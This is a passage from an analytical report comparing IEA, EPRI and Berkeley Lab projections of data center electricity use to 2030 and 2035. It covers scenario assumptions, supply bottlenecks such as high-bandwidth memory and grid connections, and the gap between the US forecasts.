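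How much EPRI's top rate of 15% underestimated growth depends on which years you count. Smith and colleagues estimate that electricity use grew 14% in 2024, slightly less than EPRI's top rate. They put growth at 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring total use to about 302 TWh in 2026, just below EPRI's highest projection for 2028. But their main shipment data cover only the first three quarters of 2025, so the 2025 figure is partly a projection and the 2026 figure is entirely one.

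## How the IEA builds its global cases, and why its US figure is lower

The IEA applies Berkeley Lab's shipment-based method to the whole world, but its 2030 projection for the United States is about a third lower than the lab's.

### From server shipments to a world total

The IEA used IDC's forecasts of server shipments to 2028 for its April 2025 projection and assumed the trend would continue after that. It also considered the demand outlook and supply constraints, and reported the resulting electricity use by region.

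In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data center electricity use grows from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or about 15% a year. The IEA expects the electricity use of accelerated servers to grow 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers. At those rates, use grows 4.8-fold over six years for accelerated servers and 1.7-fold for conventional ones. Accelerated servers used about 62 TWh in 2024 (15% of the total), so they would use about 300 TWh in 2030, not counting their cooling.

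The number of servers grows by more than 60%, partly because owners keep them longer, but fewer than 10% have accelerators even in 2030. Power per server rises substantially because more servers hold eight accelerators. Total installed capacity, including cooling, rises from around 100 GW to around 225 GW by 2030. Average draw is just under half of that capacity in both years, so the growth comes from more and larger equipment rather than higher utilization.

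More efficient cooling offsets some of the growth. The IEA expects the global average PUE to fall from 1.41 to 1.29, which saves around 90 TWh in 2030.

The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the projected growth. US data centers used 180 TWh in 2024 and are projected to use about 240 TWh more. Chinese data centers used 100 TWh and are projected to add about 175 TWh, while European ones used 70 TWh and are projected to add only about 45 TWh.

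### The four cases

The IEA published three other cases alongside the Base Case and extended all four to 2035.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2030 | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, a supply chain that expands easily, and more freedom to build where power is available | over 1,260 TWh | about 1,720 TWh |
| Base | Current regulation and industry forecasts of shipments | about 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
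| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI as in the Base Case, but more efficient software, chips and buildings | about 800 TWh | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, less investment and more local bottlenecks | about 670 TWh | about 700 TWh |

The highest and lowest cases each differ from the Base Case by about 30% in 2030 and just over 40% in 2035. In the Headwinds case, electricity use hardly grows after 2030 because efficiency gains offset most of the extra computing, as they did in the early 2010s.

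Lift-Off and Headwinds each change both demand for AI and the limits on construction, so their results don't show the effect of each separately. Berkeley Lab's sensitivity scenarios are easier to interpret because each changes one part of the model. Among the IEA's cases, High Efficiency comes closest to this because it keeps demand for AI the same as in the Base Case. Its average PUE in 2035 is 1.13, compared with 1.21 in the Base Case, which would save about 80 TWh, or roughly a third of the difference in electricity use between the two cases. The rest comes from improvements in software and chips, including the use of small AI models for simple tasks.

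### The 2026 revision

A year later, the IEA (2026) left the Base Case almost unchanged, at about 950 TWh in 2030. It estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and described that growth as in line with its projections. Use would have to grow 14% a year to reach 950 TWh by 2030.

The match is only weak evidence that the model works, because the 485 TWh is also an estimate. When the IEA published it, the four largest operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) had not yet reported their electricity use for 2025. Their combined use grew 20% in 2024, to 110 TWh, but that total is partly an estimate too, because the IEA derived Amazon's share from figures on water.

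The 2025 estimate makes Headwinds look less likely. Growth would have to drop from 17% to under 7% a year for electricity use to reach only 670 TWh in 2030. The IEA kept that case largely unchanged, but it now diverges from the Base Case somewhat later.

The update uses shipment forecasts from Omdia, whereas the 2025 edition cited IDC. Annual shipments of accelerators grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers more than triples, to about 465 TWh, partly because each year's new chips are added to those already running.

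A shipment model can't show how customers will use the chips. The IEA calculates that 10 billion AI queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use only 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for its median text prompt and OpenAI 0.34 for its average query, roughly a tenth of the figure EPRI cited in May 2024. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for heavier work, such as training, video generation and AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. None of the companies that disclosed energy per query has explained how it will divide its capacity among these uses. If demand for this heavier work is too low, companies could cancel chip orders that the forecasts count.

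In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a new figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030. It comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, a different exercise from the Base Case. The increase of about 5% could reflect stronger demand or be mostly rounding.

### Why record spending did not raise the near-term outlook

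In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA reports that capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and it expects that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. Despite this growth, the IEA moved its Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, because companies can't get chips, electrical equipment and grid connections fast enough.

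The tightest constraint on chip supply is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an accelerator fast enough to keep it busy. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. This memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months to around three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

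Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case already adds servers at roughly that rate, so Lift-Off can't add many more before 2028. Some of the extra spending also goes toward higher chip prices rather than more chips.

Other shortages affect later stages of a project:

- **Chip packaging.** This is the last step in making a chip, when the manufacturer encloses the silicon and connects it to power. Packaging capacity for high-end chips held back production in 2025.
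- **Transformers.** Buyers wait two to three years on average.
- **Gas turbines.** Delivery can take around five years, so a turbine ordered today may not generate any power before 2031.
- **Grid connections.** The wait can be five to ten years in many places.

These waits can overlap, since a developer can order a transformer while waiting for a grid connection. In 2025 the IEA estimated that around 20% of the data center additions in its Base Case were at risk of delay. If all of them slipped past 2030, data center demand in that year would be roughly 100 TWh lower.

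Some developers in the United States are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site with natural gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of this generation could be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. But to supply power reliably, a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and gas turbines are scarce.

The evidence for a slowdown is mixed. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centers built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. The agency also thinks demand could turn out higher after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded and grid operators have caught up.

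The IEA gives the project pipeline much less weight than EPRI does. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centers, had requested about 63 GW of grid connections as of December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA concludes that these requests are not a reliable guide to demand, because developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of the projects.

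### The gap for the United States

The three forecasters' latest figures for US data centers in 2030 are far apart.

| Forecaster | Published | Central figure | Range | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | about 420–430 TWh | not given for the US | excluded |
| EPRI | February 2026 | just under 600 TWh (Medium scenario) | 380–790 TWh | included |
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | June 2026 | 649 TWh | 521–843 TWh | excluded |

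The IEA's numbers for the US add up to 420 TWh, while Smith and colleagues put its projection at about 430 TWh. Both figures are near the bottom of EPRI's range and well below Berkeley Lab's lowest projection. If US use in the Lift-Off Case rose in proportion to global use, it would reach about 570 TWh, which is less than Berkeley Lab's central figure.

The IEA does not seem to have published a new total for US data centers in 2026, but one can be estimated from its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. It forecasts that total US demand will grow by nearly 2% a year to 2030, with data centers accounting for around half of the increase, or a little over 200 TWh after 2025. If US data center demand grew as fast as data center demand worldwide in 2025, it was about 210 TWh that year and would reach roughly 425 TWh in 2030. This rough estimate suggests that the IEA has hardly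 changed its projection.

Smith and colleagues say that the gap shows how sensitive long-term forecasts are to assumptions about shipments of servers and accelerators. They don't break it down, but the published figures make it possible to test other explanations. Three of them are real but fairly small:

- **Starting point.** Applying the IEA's growth to the lab's slightly higher estimate for 2024 would add just under 30 TWh in 2030.
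- **Cooling.** The lab expects an average US PUE of 1.36 in 2030, compared with the IEA's world average of 1.29. Using 1.29 would take about 33 TWh off the lab's total.
- **Location of chips.** If a quarter of the custom AI chips that the lab counts were abroad, its total would fall by about 25 TWh.

Together these explain about 85 TWh of a gap of roughly 220 TWh. Construction delays, which the lab's model leaves out, would not close much of the rest because they would lower both figures. Delaying 20% of the additions in each projection would cut the lab's total by about 90 TWh and the IEA's US figure by almost 50 TWh.

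The age of the data probably matters more. The IEA used IDC's 2024 forecasts, while the lab had data up to November 2025, which reflect larger and more powerful chips. But the IEA was already at or below the bottom of the lab's range when their data were of similar age. In December 2024, the lab's lowest projection for 2028 was 325 TWh, while steady growth from 180 TWh to the IEA's 420 TWh would reach about 317 TWh in 2028. The IEA's figure may have been lower because it expected supply constraints to hold back more servers.

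Assumptions about server utilization, by contrast, seem to narrow the gap. The IEA describes accelerated servers as already highly utilized, while the lab now assumes that inference servers are idle about 80% of the time. If the IEA adopted the lab's assumption, its figure would probably fall further. The two projections must therefore differ even more in the number and size of AI servers than in electricity use.

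The figures for AI servers broadly support the lab's explanation, as long as "shipments" reflects the power of each server as well as the number of servers. In the lab's reference case, US AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030, excluding cooling. That is more than the roughly 300 TWh that the IEA's 2025 growth rates imply for accelerated servers worldwide. The two organizations define AI servers slightly differently, but not by enough to affect this comparison.

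The lab's projection is harder to reconcile with the memory shortage. Servers that use 357 TWh a year draw about 41 GW on average. The lab's inputs imply that servers draw about 36% of their rated power on average, so their combined rating would be about 113 GW. If servers last five years, manufacturers would have to ship all of them between 2026 and 2030, or about 23 GW a year for the United States alone. That is close to the 25 GW a year that analysts think memory production can support worldwide through 2027, and above the roughly 20 GW a year that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030.

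This doesn't rule out the lab's figure, because IDC's forecasts account for memory production, and shipments could be lower at first and much higher once new memory factories open. But reaching 649 TWh would seem to require either a rapid end to the shortage or a very large US share of the world's chips.

### What the gap means for the world total

If US data centers used 649 TWh in 2030 and the world total were 950 TWh, all other countries together would use about 300 TWh, only around 65 TWh more than in 2024. The IEA expects China alone to add 175 TWh, so the lab's US figure and the IEA's world total are compatible only if growth outside the United States nearly stops.

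Adding the lab's 649 TWh for the United States to the IEA's 2025 projection for other countries, about 515 TWh, gives a world total of nearly 1,170 TWh. Neither organization has published this sum. It is closer to the original Lift-Off Case than to the Base Case. It may be too high because, when chips are scarce, those that go to the United States are not available elsewhere.

The two projections already diverge in 2026. Berkeley Lab expects US data centers to add nearly 70 TWh of demand this year. At 14% growth, the IEA's path to 950 TWh would add about the same amount worldwide.
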